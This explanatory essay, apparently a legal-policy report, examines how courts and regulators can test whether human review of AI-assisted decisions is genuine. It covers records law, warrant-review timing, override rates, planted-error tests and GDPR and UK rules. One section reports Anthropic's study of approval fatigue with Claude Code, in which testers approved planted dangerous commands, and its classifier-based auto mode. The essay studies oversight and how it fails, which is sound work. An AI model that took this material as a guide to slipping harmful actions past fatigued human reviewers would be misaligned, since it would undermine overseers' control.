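An agency may be able to keep a document secret even if it plainly considered that document. The deliberative process privilege protects material that officials produced before a decision as part of making it, such as a memo recommending one option over another. Purely factual material is usually not protected, unless disclosing it would reveal the advice. Courts recognise the privilege because staff may stop giving frank advice if they expect it to become public.

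A judge can override the privilege when a challenger's need for the evidence is strong enough. In 1998 the D.C. Circuit held that the privilege does not apply at all when the lawsuit is about the government's intent, as discrimination claims often are. The Supreme Court held in 1975 that an internal memo also loses protection if the agency expressly adopts it as the explanation for its final decision.

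The D.C. Circuit in 2019 and the Ninth Circuit in 2024 held that deliberative documents are generally not part of the administrative record at all, so an agency need not list them and a challenger may never learn that they exist. Other judges have required a list, and the government did supply one in the humanities case. According to Clearinghouse's summary, McMahon ordered the government in February 2026 to produce all 96 disputed documents it had withheld. The summary says she found that officials who were not lawyers had been coordinating between agencies, not discussing legal strategy, and that DOGE's lawyers had no authority to represent other agencies. These reasons concern legal advice, so they do little to settle how far the privilege for deliberation covers AI.

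It is an open question whether the privilege should cover a model's advice. The chance that a court will read a model's memo will not make the memo less frank, so the usual reason for secrecy seems not to apply to it. The agency's best reply is that an official's prompts may reveal half-formed doubts and abandoned arguments. An official who expects a judge to read every prompt may stop asking a model for the best case against their own view, which is one of the more useful things to ask it. That seems a fair reason to protect some of the official's prompts, but it would not justify hiding a standard prompt run on more than a thousand grants, which is closer to a rule than to a private thought.

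### Taking advice without rubber-stamping it

Secrecy about advice also causes difficulty when the law requires an agency to make its own decision. The leading case is *U.S. Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004). Federal law required large local phone companies to lease parts of their networks to competitors that would otherwise struggle to enter the market. Congress told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to decide which parts. The FCC let state regulators make some of those decisions, market by market.

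The D.C. Circuit held that the FCC could not delegate its decisions to the states. Courts presume that an agency may delegate to its own staff, but that it may not delegate to outsiders unless Congress has clearly allowed it. Outsiders may have different aims, and delegating to them makes it hard to tell who is responsible for a bad decision. The FCC could still have outsiders gather facts or give advice, but it could not rubber-stamp their decisions and call them advice, and a vague claim to have the final say would not be enough. The FCC pointed out that anyone unhappy with a state's decision could ask it for a ruling, but the court noted that nothing assured the FCC would ever answer.

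McMahon did not rely on this case, but the facts before her fit it well. The executive orders gave DOGE the job of advising agency heads, but in practice DOGE overruled McDonald, whom it was supposed to be advising. His claim to have made the final decision was the kind of assertion the D.C. Circuit had warned about.

The rule is harder to apply to software. A model that an agency runs itself looks more like a staff assistant than an outside regulator, and no one has given it any legal power. Using a contractor's system comes closer to the FCC's mistake if the contractor also chooses the threshold at which the system recommends ending someone's benefits. A private company may then have decided how ill a person must be to qualify, and the agency's officials may not know where the threshold is.

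A judge can tell whether an agency rubber-stamped advice only by comparing the advice with the decision. If the agency can treat every AI recommendation as privileged, the judge will see only a signed decision and a good explanation, and will have to presume that the official did the thinking. The privilege would then protect the agencies that did the least thinking of their own. Courts that take *U.S. Telecom* seriously should therefore require agencies to include at least the AI's recommendation in the record, even if they protect the official's notes about it.

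### What existing law already covers

The AI's output has the strongest case for inclusion in the record. ChatGPT's answers were in the spreadsheets that DOGE used to choose the grants, so the decision-makers had considered them. The same reasoning should cover the recommendation and the three paragraphs of reasons in the benefits case. The agency might claim privilege for a recommendation it did not follow, but it could hardly do so for reasons it had sent out as its own. It is less clear whether the record must include outputs the official discarded. Suppose the official asked the model three times and used the only answer that favoured ending the payment. The official saw the other two answers, and they would help the woman a great deal, but the agency would probably call them drafts.

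The prompt belongs in the record when it sets the test that people have to meet. McMahon required the government to disclose its criteria and how it had applied them, and for hundreds of grants the prompt was the criterion. The outputs alone would have been misleading, because a column of yeses looks like a finding that each project promoted DEI. A reader needs the words "at all" in the prompt to see how little a yes meant. The text given to the model matters for the same reason, since Fox supplied a short description and not the application. But an agency could reasonably treat a request to shorten a paragraph or correct its grammar as part of drafting, and few challengers would gain much from seeing it.

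The content the reviewer saw also belongs in the record, because the papers put before the decision-maker are the core of any record. In an AI system, that content may be on a screen that changes. If the official saw a summary and the medical report was one click away, a file that simply contains both will give a judge the wrong impression of what the official saw. Agencies could save a copy of the screen at the moment of approval, but it is doubtful that current law requires this. It is even less clear that the record must show the layout, such as a green "approve" button beside a grey one for disagreeing, although the layout may affect what reviewers do.

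The log of when the official opened the file and clicked is harder to classify. An agency can argue that it falls outside the record because the official did not consider it. But the log does not reveal anyone's deliberations, and the order in *KFC*, which required the labour board to state who had taken part and when, suggests that a court can ask for such facts without allowing wider discovery.

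Lawyers could argue most about whether the record must include the model's version and settings. Ascher and Lewis think agencies must explain their language models, which would probably include both. But officials don't consider a version number when they make a decision, and the humanities plaintiffs won without the opinion ever mentioning which version of ChatGPT Fox used. The version and settings would matter more to the woman, because her lawyer might want to rerun the report through the same model to see whether the answer changes. Without them, a different answer would prove very little. Suppliers may also claim that parts of the system are trade secrets and refuse to disclose them. Caputo's dossier would put both the version and those refusals in the record, but it is only a proposal.

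A few people have obtained technical details through constitutional claims instead. In 2017 a federal judge in Texas let Houston teachers go to trial on a claim that their school district had denied them due process, because it could end their jobs using scores they could not check, produced by a private company's secret formula. The district later settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores it could not verify. This argument requires something the Constitution protects, such as a job or a benefit already granted, so it might help the woman but not a first-time applicant for a discretionary grant.

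An official's edits to an AI draft may be the best evidence that a person thought about it, but they are probably also the easiest item to withhold. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that government biologists' draft opinions on a proposed environmental rule were protected from disclosure under the freedom of information law, even though no later opinion on that version of the rule followed. An official's changes to a model's draft would probably receive similar protection. The agency can choose to disclose them, and will want to when they show the official correcting an error, such as changing 400 metres to 40. When there are no edits, it has a strong incentive to claim that protection for the draft. A judge could discourage this by refusing to let an agency say that its officials check AI drafts carefully while it withholds the drafts.

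All of this assumes that someone saved the material. Federal law requires officials to preserve records of government business, but a chatbot account may delete conversations automatically. A similar problem arose in the humanities case, where McDonald had set his messages on the Signal app to disappear within days. The plaintiffs asked for sanctions against the government, but McMahon refused, even assuming that officials should have kept the messages. The plaintiffs had won without them, so the loss had not harmed their case, and they had not proved that anyone deleted messages to keep them out of the lawsuit.

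If the benefits agency lost the prompt, the woman could show harm more easily than the scholars could, because she would have little other evidence. A judge could then order measures to make up for the loss. But the judge could presume that the missing prompt would have helped the woman only if she proved that someone had let it disappear to keep her from using it.

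## Do time, disagreement and written reasons show real scrutiny?

Suppose the woman's lawyer gets everything the agency saved. Her file was open for nine seconds, the official agreed with the AI 98 per cent of the time, and the comment box contains the word "agreed". Most judges would think this looked bad, but they would mainly be relying on common sense about how careless people behave. Researchers can test whether reviewers who take longer, disagree more or write more catch more mistakes by giving them work with known errors and counting how many they find.

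### Three minutes for a search warrant

The largest study of review times covers judges reviewing search warrants. American police usually need a warrant, which is a judge's approval, to search someone's home or phone. An officer swears a written statement of the facts, and the judge decides whether they justify the search. Utah handles most warrants online, and its system records to the second when a judge opens and decides each application. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) used these records to time 33,465 reviews by 119 judges between March 2017 and January 2020.

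The median review took three minutes and three seconds, and about one approval in ten took less than a minute. Excluding applications that officers withdrew, judges approved 93 per cent on the first submission and 98 per cent eventually. Review time was barely correlated with the length of the application (0.07, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). When the researchers controlled for the type of warrant, the judge and other factors, each extra ten words added only about a second. That is a rate of 600 words a minute, while an average adult reads non-fiction at about 240.

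Utah's courts dispute the findings. The state judiciary says it pointed out inaccuracies in the data almost a year before publication, and that its own figures show an average review time of about 12 minutes (KSL NewsRadio, *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions*, 2026). The alleged inaccuracies could matter, but a 12-minute average is compatible with a three-minute median, because a few applications left open for hours will pull up the average. The researchers' average was nearly 23 minutes before they removed the 17 longest reviews, and nine minutes after.

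It is harder to say whether three minutes is too short. De Figueiredo and colleagues say they don't know how long a review should take or how many applications deserved approval. They read 231 randomly chosen approved applications and found several with very thin grounds. They then read 40 that judges had approved within a minute. One judge took 46 seconds to approve an application with nearly 2,700 words in support of a no-knock night-time raid. Another took 39 seconds to approve a warrant for a rose gold iPhone, though the warrant did not say whose phone it was.

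A careful reader would probably have noticed the missing name. But the researchers did not compare error rates for quick and slow approvals, so we can't tell how many bad warrants a longer review would have stopped.

### Does more time catch more mistakes?

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours for each application when they are promoted. After a promotion, examiners search less for earlier inventions and grant more patents, which are less likely to be valid. This evidence is more convincing than a comparison between fast and slow people because the quality of the work fell after working conditions changed.

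An experiment with students suggests why it would still be hard to set a minimum time. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, asked students on an American data science course to write a short research proposal. An AI model then suggested eight changes, four of them deliberately flawed. One was to use a made-up theory, with references that did not exist. The main comparison involved 129 students, who accepted or rejected each suggestion. About half also had to write a reason for every decision.

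In both groups, students who accepted all eight suggestions, including the four bad ones, were faster than the rest. Among students who did not have to write reasons, the median time was 53 seconds for those who accepted everything and 121 seconds for the others. Among students who had to write reasons, the medians were 123 and 297 seconds. Two minutes was therefore typical of a selective student in the first group and an uncritical one in the second. An auditor who treated two minutes as the sign of a proper review would have passed many students who accepted every suggestion.

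What a reviewer checks may matter more than how long the review takes. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports a test in which reviewers checked AI-drafted briefs, some of which contained a wrong figure. Reviewers corrected the figure in all 20 reviews where they looked up a source line that exposed the error. In all 16 reviews where they let the error through, they had never looked at such a line. The results may not always be so clear-cut with people, but *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a similar finding from a study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent. They felt confident but missed defects that caused no visible failure, because they ran general checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose the defects.

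In the benefits case, knowing whether the official opened the page where the doctor wrote "40 metres" would therefore be more useful than knowing how many minutes the whole file was open. Software could log which pages the official opened. An official who never opened that page could have learned the right figure only from the AI's summary.

Spending the same time on every case isn't necessarily a good sign either. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to check selectively, such as by concentrating on borderline marks or on the kinds of answer the AI tended to mark too generously. A log of selective checking would show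 many unopened answers, even though the reviewer might have found more errors. The workshops recorded participants' opinions, so they don't show which approach caught more errors.

Time records are most convincing when they show that proper review was impossible. According to *Flow-by-Flow*, the number of outputs multiplied by the time each one needs must not exceed the reviewers' available time. Suppose an agency has ten officials who can each spend six hours a day on review, and the AI produces 1,200 recommendations a day that need ten minutes each. The agency needs 200 hours a day and has 60, so at most 30 per cent of the recommendations can get a full review. This calculation doesn't require observing the officials at work, though people will dispute the ten-minute estimate.

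### What an override rate can and cannot show

The override rate, the share of AI recommendations that reviewers change or reject, is easy to count but can easily be misread. If reviewers never rejected good recommendations, the rate would be the share of recommendations that are wrong multiplied by the share of those errors that reviewers catch. A rate of 4 per cent could then mean that 5 per cent of recommendations were wrong and reviewers caught four-fifths of them, leaving 1 per cent of final decisions wrong. It could also mean that 20 per cent were wrong and reviewers caught one-fifth, leaving 16 per cent of final decisions wrong.

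A falling rate is just as ambiguous. If officials get tired and catch fewer errors, the agency will hear about fewer errors, and its managers may conclude that the AI has improved.

A high override rate can result from random rejections. Imagine that 50 of 1,000 recommendations to stop or continue a payment are wrong, and that an official rejects 50 at random. On average, the official will correct two or three mistakes and turn about 47 good decisions into bad ones. A colleague who rejects exactly the 50 wrong recommendations will have the same override rate.

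Comparing people who do the same work is more informative. Utah judges review warrant applications in shifts, so judges in the same district should see a broadly similar mix. De Figueiredo and colleagues found that some judges approved nearly everything while others in the same district approved less than 80 per cent. The researchers think judges who approve everything may be treating the review as a formality. That is plausible, but police officers told the researchers that they sometimes held back an application until a friendlier judge came on duty, so the judges may not have seen similar applications.

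Experiments can separate good agreement from bad because the researchers know which advice is wrong. In an influential early set, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) tested whether people in the Netherlands follow an algorithm more readily than a human expert who gives the same advice. They found no sign of this kind of automation bias in two experiments with 605 and 904 people, or in a third with 1,345 civil servants. In the second experiment, people were more likely to follow advice that matched stereotypes about an ethnic group, whether it came from an algorithm or a person. The civil servants did not show this pattern. The researchers thought they had been made more alert to discrimination by a recent scandal, in which Dutch authorities, partly relying on an algorithm, had wrongly accused thousands of parents of benefit fraud.

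These results count against the simplest fear, that officials trust anything a computer tells them. They do not show that officials are good at catching errors, since a person can follow bad advice from an algorithm and from an expert equally often.

Later experiments suggest that the rate depends on who is reviewing and how much effort disagreeing takes. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the American public followed wrong AI advice in 9.0 per cent of trials, and cadets at the West Point military academy in 3.9 per cent. The cadets' training or experience may have helped them resist bad advice, but did not seem to make them similarly willing to accept good advice. In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2,784 people labelling data with an AI's help corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra effort. Nevada's plan to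 investigate every referee who disagreed with its software would add far more effort than that.

Reviewers may also notice a mistake without leaving a trace. In *EduPanel* (2026), education experts checked three AI agents' ratings of teaching videos, including wrong ratings that researchers had planted. The experts disagreed with 44 per cent of the planted errors and only 10 per cent of the correct ratings, so they could partly tell the two apart. But they revised their own ratings in 21 per cent of cases where the AI was wrong and 17 per cent where it was right. An auditor who saw only the revisions would have had little evidence that the experts had noticed the errors.

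### Deciding first and giving reasons

An agency could hide the AI's recommendation until the official has recorded a decision. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which means designing software so that people have to think before they accept an answer. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) cites a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos in which such designs made people less likely to follow wrong AI advice. But people liked and trusted these designs less than ones that simply gave them the answer, and office staff tend to work around steps they dislike.

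Cognitive forcing does not always help. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites a 2014 trial in which it failed to reduce medical students' diagnostic errors. The trial is only loosely comparable, because it involved no AI advice and tested whether students could be taught to question their own first diagnosis. A first decision can also be wrong, and *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) warns that compulsory checking may make people more attached to it or become a formality.

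Even so, a recorded first decision is good evidence. If the official in the benefits case had decided to end the payment before seeing that the AI recommended it, the agency could show that a person had reached the result independently. If the official had decided to continue the payment and switched within seconds of seeing the recommendation, the woman's lawyer would have good reason to ask why. This method requires officials to do the work they would have done without the AI, so an agency that bought the system to save time might use the method only for a sample of cases.

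The evidence for making people write reasons is encouraging. In Tao and colleagues' experiment, students who had to explain their decisions accepted 41 per cent of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65 per cent among students who did not. They also accepted good suggestions at least as often, so they had not just become more suspicious of all suggestions. The sample was small and the students had little at stake, but the two groups differed on all four kinds of flaw.

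The written reasons were often poor. Students defended flawed suggestions with remarks such as "worth adding" and "it's reasonable". Some wrote "Not really necessary" about every flawed suggestion, and a court familiar with the prison cases would probably take that repetition as a sign of copying. Yet these students had correctly rejected every flawed suggestion. They may have thought carefully and not bothered to explain, or had a vague feeling that happened to be right.

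So having to write a reason can improve a decision even when no reader could see the improvement in the reason itself. That fits Aida's worry about officials who let a language model write their reasons.

### How often people approve what AI agents do

Companies that make AI agents can see millions of approvals, and one of them, Anthropic, has published detailed figures. Its coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked the user for permission before running a command or changing a file. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

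According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of these permission requests. About half of active users of the command-line version had also written rules that let some commands run without a request, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks turned off. But users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that the agent showed them before starting work. People seem to look harder at one large choice than at the many small ones that follow from it, although plans may also give them more to object to.

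Users could approve 97 per cent of commands and still be careful, because most of the commands were probably harmless. To test whether people would catch a dangerous one, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for what they thought was an ordinary coding study. Once in each session, it replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which could not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5 per cent of those that appeared after 50 or more other requests.

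This is the best evidence so far that people who approve an agent's actions in bulk miss dangerous ones. It may overstate the problem, because the testers worked in a test environment and might have read more carefully if they could have deleted their own employer's database. The company also had a product to promote. Still, nearly all the testers who had already clicked "approve" 50 times went on to approve a dangerous action.

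Anthropic responded by asking people less often. In August 2026 it made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on several of its plans. In this mode, a second AI system checks each action and blocks those that look destructive or send data outside the user's environment. It blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands in the same test. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to prompting the user. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

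This looks like a sensible trade for a firm that only wants to stop bad commands. But a firm that has promised a customer or regulator that a person approves every action cannot use auto mode, because it removes that approval. The firm would have to keep a human review that catches about one dangerous command in seven, or renegotiate the promise.

### Planted mistakes and airport X-rays

Anthropic's test used a seeded error, a known mistake placed among real cases to see whether reviewers catch it. Seeding is useful because real errors may be rare and nobody knows where they are. If 1 per cent of an AI's recommendations are wrong, an auditor would have to redo about 1,000 cases to find ten errors. An auditor who plants ten errors can immediately count how many the official caught.

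Airports have used the method for longer than almost anyone. Their version, threat image projection, works on the X-ray machines that scan passengers' bags:

1. The software takes an image of a gun, knife or bomb from a library and adds it to the X-ray of a real bag.
2. The screener has a short time to press a button if they see a threat.
3. If they press it, a message tells them that the threat was artificial, and the image disappears so that they can inspect the real bag. If they don't, a message tells them that they missed it.
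4. The computer records the result, and also records alarms raised when it had projected nothing.

American airports began using it in the late 1990s. The authorities turned it off after the attacks of September 2001 because they feared delays and panic. They started bringing it back in 2003 with a library of about 2,400 images.

Threat image projection measures how often a screener detects the kinds of threat in the library during an ordinary shift. This shows much more than a signature or a reading time can, but it doesn't measure how often the airport stops a weapon. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover American testers got banned items through checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Those tests covered the whole checkpoint, including searches of passengers' bodies, which projected images can't test.

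Projecting threat images also changes the performance it is meant to measure. In a 2005 laboratory experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images of cluttered objects for a target missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. Planting threats gives screeners more to find and may therefore keep them alert, which is good for safety. But an official who does well in a week with many planted errors may do worse in a week with none.

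The results also depend on the kind of error planted. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The doctors caught about a quarter to a third of the planted errors, and did about as badly with missing information as with false statements. The table lists this study with the other planted-error experiments.

| Reviewers | Planted errors | Share caught | Source |
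|---|---|---|---|
| Paid software testers | A dangerous command | 14% | Anthropic |
| Doctors | Errors in draft messages to patients | About 25–33% | *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* |
| Education experts | Wrong ratings of teaching videos | 44% | *EduPanel* |
| Students | Flawed suggestions for their own proposals | 35%, or 59% if they had to give reasons | Tao and colleagues |

The tasks were too different for these figures to show that students are better reviewers than doctors. Even within one experiment, the size of the error made a large difference. The experts in *EduPanel* caught 29 per cent of the planted ratings that were two points out and 55 per cent of those that were four points out. An agency could therefore raise its officials' detection rate just by planting larger errors.

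A small number of seeded errors also gives only a rough estimate of an official's catch rate. If an official catches eight out of ten, the result is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 44 to 97 per cent. Franziska Hofer and Adrian Schwaninger, who studied airport screeners, recommended in 2005 that anyone judging an individual should combine a lot of results and use a large library that represents the real threats. The benefits agency could judge its staff as a whole fairly quickly, but it would need months of seeded errors to say much about one official.

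The agency would also need to stop the seeded errors from hurting anyone. A projected image of a gun disappears from the screen, but if an official approves a planted recommendation to end someone's payment, that payment could stop. The agency could invent claimants for the test, or intercept the decision before it takes effect.

### What happens when reviewers know the measure

Time, disagreement and written reasons are harder to use as evidence of real scrutiny once people's jobs depend on the results. If there is an easier way to get a good score, a reviewer can look careful without being careful.

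Time is the easiest to fake, because an official can leave a file open without reading it. The minister in *Po'oi* at least had to put his name to the reading time he certified. De Figueiredo and colleagues reject a compulsory timer for judges because it would make police wait longer but might not make any judge read more. They would prefer random audits by other judges, and think judges should see data on their own reviews. Judges they spoke to were shocked that anyone ever approved a warrant in under a minute.

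Counting disagreements can make decisions worse. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2025) describes an experiment in which 450 freelance workers sorted images into categories. They gave an answer, saw the AI's recommendation and could then switch. An evaluator helped decide who would get more work at double the pay. The evaluator saw how accurate each worker was and, for some workers, also how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

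Workers whose reliance on the AI was visible switched answers less often than the other group (26.2 per cent of cases against 30.5 per cent) and were less accurate (76.4 per cent against 79.1 per cent). They knew that the evaluator had been told to judge only how accurate they would be. They also spent about two seconds longer on their first answers but did not get more of them right. An auditor who looked at time and disagreement would have preferred the less accurate group.

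The workers had reason to worry. When Almog later asked some of them to rate other workers, they marked people down for following the AI. Following three more recommendations lowered a worker's rating slightly more than getting an answer wrong. If an agency published each official's override rate, its officials might well start rejecting good recommendations to look independent. The same pressure could improve decisions where the AI is worse than the officials, but the agency would first have to know that the AI is worse.

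Officials who must give reasons can have a model write them. If they had to record a decision before seeing the AI's recommendation, they could enter whatever came to mind or give the file to a different chatbot.

Tests with seeded errors are harder to cheat on, because reviewers ordinarily score well by finding mistakes. But reviewers can learn what the planted mistakes look like, just as an airport screener may get very good at finding the same test pistol if it appears every few weeks. An official who flags every recommendation will catch every seeded error, so the agency also has to count false alarms. Insiders can also warn the people being tested. In 2006 the inspector general of the US Department of Homeland Security reported that staff at San Francisco airport had tracked undercover testers on security cameras and tipped off the screeners.

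Auditors can look for this by comparing the shares of seeded and natural errors that reviewers catch. If reviewers catch 90 per cent of the seeded errors and 30 per cent of the natural ones, they have probably learned to recognise the seeded ones, or the seeded ones were too easy. *Counting the Bandages* describes a plan to make this comparison. The plan failed because the 140 AI-drafted briefs contained no natural errors.

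That result is useful evidence about the AI, but weaker than it sounds. When a run of cases contains no errors, we can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below roughly three divided by the number of cases. For 140 briefs, that limit is about 2 per cent, and even that is optimistic because the briefs came from only 20 sets of documents. To show that its AI was wrong less than once in a thousand cases, an agency would need about 3,000 cases in a row without an error, and someone would have to check each one properly.

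## What statutes require and who must prove it

Suppose the benefits agency recorded only the official's login and the time of the click, not which pages the official opened, and the official has since left. Nobody can now show whether a person considered the woman's case. A court still has to rule, and it will rule against the side that has the burden of proof.

Lawyers call this the burden of proof. When an American court reviews the agency's decision, the woman normally carries it. She must show that the review failed, and the court starts by presuming that the agency acted properly (the presumption of regularity). Australian judges can count the government's failure to call a witness against it, but that does not shift the burden. European data protection law instead requires the organisation to be able to show that it complied.

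### The duty to demonstrate compliance

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, an organisation that decides why and how to use such data is a controller. Article 5 lists the basic principles, including lawfulness, fairness and accuracy, and Article 5(2) says the controller must "be able to demonstrate compliance" with them. Article 24 extends this duty to the rest of the regulation.

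The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this duty in December 2023, in a case against the Bulgarian tax agency. Hackers had broken into the agency's systems and published data on more than six million people, one of whom sued. The Court held that the break-in did not by itself prove that the agency's security was inadequate, but that the agency had to prove its security was adequate. Claimants seeking compensation must still prove that they suffered harm.

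That ruling was about data security. Its reasoning should also apply to human review, because the controller holds the evidence in both cases, but the Court has not yet said so as plainly.

### A person at the end of the process

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. It allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. When a controller relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

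EU regulators tried to stop organisations from escaping this rule by just having someone click "approve". Their guidelines, finalised in 2018, require human involvement to be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, according to the summary in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023). Under the guidelines, the reviewer should also consider all the relevant data. Controllers should record how far people are involved, and at what stage, in the impact assessment they write for risky uses of data.

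According to a passage quoted in lecture slides on Zwenneblog (2022), a Leiden law professor's site, a decision is not solely automated if a person reviews it and takes other factors into account. A court might look for such factors, so the woman's lawyer could ask the agency to name one thing the official considered besides the AI's recommendation.

Sometimes one organisation runs the software and another employs the person who uses its output. SCHUFA, a German company, scores people on how likely they are to repay their debts. A woman who had been refused a loan asked how it had calculated her score, and SCHUFA explained only the basics, calling the rest a trade secret. A German court asked the Court of Justice whether the score itself was an automated decision, even though a bank decided on the loan.

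The Court's legal adviser, Advocate General Pikamäe, thought producing a credit score could itself be an automated decision. Biber (2024), in *Between Humans and Machines*, describes the opinion as an argument about effects, because the bank's step is purely formal if the score settles the outcome in advance. The Court agreed in December 2023. It held that producing the score is an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to make, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise the applicant could be left unprotected, because SCHUFA would say it had decided nothing and the bank would not know how the score worked.

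The Court did not say how much reliance counts as "strongly". According to the German court, a poor score led to refusal in almost every case. A benefits agency that buys recommendations from a contractor and follows 98 per cent of them might look similar, even if its officials agree so often because the system is usually right. The ruling makes evidence about a reviewer's habits relevant to the legal question of who made the decision.

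### What Uber could not show

Uber accused four drivers of fraud and permanently closed their accounts. The drivers argued that software had made the decisions. Uber answered that its software only flagged possible fraud, that a specialist team then investigated, and that two employees had to agree before an account was closed. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted this description of the procedure as sufficient, according to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*.

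It was not enough for the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, which ruled for three of the four drivers on 4 April 2023. Uber said that people in its Kraków risk team had investigated every case by hand, but it had not shown that their work was much more than "a purely symbolic act", in the translation used by Fountain Court, a set of London barristers' chambers. Two summaries of the ruling, BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* and WageIndicator's *April 2023*, suggest what was missing:

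- an explanation of how the employees had influenced the three decisions;
- any sign that Uber had contacted the three drivers or let them respond;
- examples or figures for drivers whom the team had spoken to after a temporary block, and whose answers had then helped decide the outcome.

Uber won against the fourth driver. It said it had interviewed this driver before closing the account, which nobody disputed, and the court found it plausible that a person had really been involved.

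Without evidence about the cases themselves, the court gave little weight to a rule that two people must agree, even though that rule is stricter than most companies' procedures. It gave a lot of weight to a single interview, perhaps too much. The Arkansas prison committee also met David Williams in person, and nothing he said could have freed him.

It is unclear whether the court put the burden of proof on Uber. Dutch procedure normally puts it on the party relying on a fact, and slides on Zwenneblog (2023) raise the question of whether the ruling partly reversed this. The court's criticism that Uber had not explained enough fits a milder reading, because Dutch judges can expect a detailed answer from a party that holds all the information, even when the other side has the burden. On that reading, Uber might have won by giving a few examples and figures. Under a full reversal, it would also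 have had to persuade the court that the review was real, and would have lost if the evidence was evenly balanced.

The drivers won access to information but did not get their accounts back. Metikoš reports that a company must disclose the factors behind an automated decision and their relative weight, in enough detail for the person to understand the reasons, and that trade secrets do not justify withholding everything. Uber was slow to comply, and a further ruling in October 2023 cost it €584,000 in penalties, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

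But the Court of Appeal limited this right to solely automated decisions. A company that proves human review therefore also avoids the duty to explain its algorithm. Metikoš regrets this and prefers the view of the Austrian regulator, which granted a request for such an explanation in 2020 even though the decision was not fully automated.

The same court gave two other rulings that day, one against Ola, a rival ride-hailing company. Ola's drivers had asked about its "fraud probability score" and the earnings profile it kept on each of them. In 2021 the district court had ordered Ola to explain one fully automated decision, which van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) describe as the first time a Dutch court recognised a right to such an explanation. According to Biber's account of the three rulings, the automated decisions on appeal included assigning rides, setting prices and calculating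 fraud scores. Nobody could sensibly approve each of those by hand, so a company that automates them needs one of the exceptions in Article 22 rather than better evidence of human review.

That point is now back in court in Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, where a foundation claims that Uber sets drivers' pay and allocates trips without any human involvement, in breach of Article 22. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to reword Article 22 as a list of permitted cases, and to let companies rely on the contract exception even when a person could have made the decision. The proposal would leave open what counts as "solely".

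### The British version

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has since replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. The new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not cover earlier decisions. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from a ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards.

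The statute now contains the test that used to appear only in guidance. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision depends on profiling. Ministers can make regulations stating that certain kinds of cases do or do not have meaningful human involvement. *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), the matching provision for law enforcement, gives them the same power.

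The details are in draft guidance that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then the UK's data protection regulator, published in March 2026. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the reviewer should:

1. assess the decision at a point when this can affect the outcome;
2. be able to influence the outcome;
3. have the discretion and authority to change the decision;
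4. have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks;
5. take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer should do this for every decision before it takes effect, and the organisation should keep a record of how the person was involved. Designing the system does not count, and neither do spot checks, because they miss some decisions. An agency that tests a random thousand of its decisions may learn a great deal about its error rate, but that would not show that a person had reviewed the woman's case.

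The regulator had already applied this test to employers. Most employers it spoke to thought their recruitment software only supported decisions, since a manager looked at the scores and chose the candidates. But they could not consistently show how they stopped busy managers from relying too heavily on the scores. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* gives the example of a manager who reads the "green" applications but only glances at the "red" ones before rejecting them. Those rejections are solely automated because the manager rubber-stamped them, even though a person clicked the button and may have read the green applications carefully.

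The regulator took this approach before the new Act. In 2019 it warned that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they really assessed its output (Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019)). In practice, the organisation is expected to explain a high rate of agreement.

Failing to prove human review usually has milder consequences for an employer in the UK than in the EU. A UK employer may still use the software, but must tell candidates about the decision and let them respond, ask for human intervention and contest the result. An employer that has been treating its decisions as human ones has probably done none of this.

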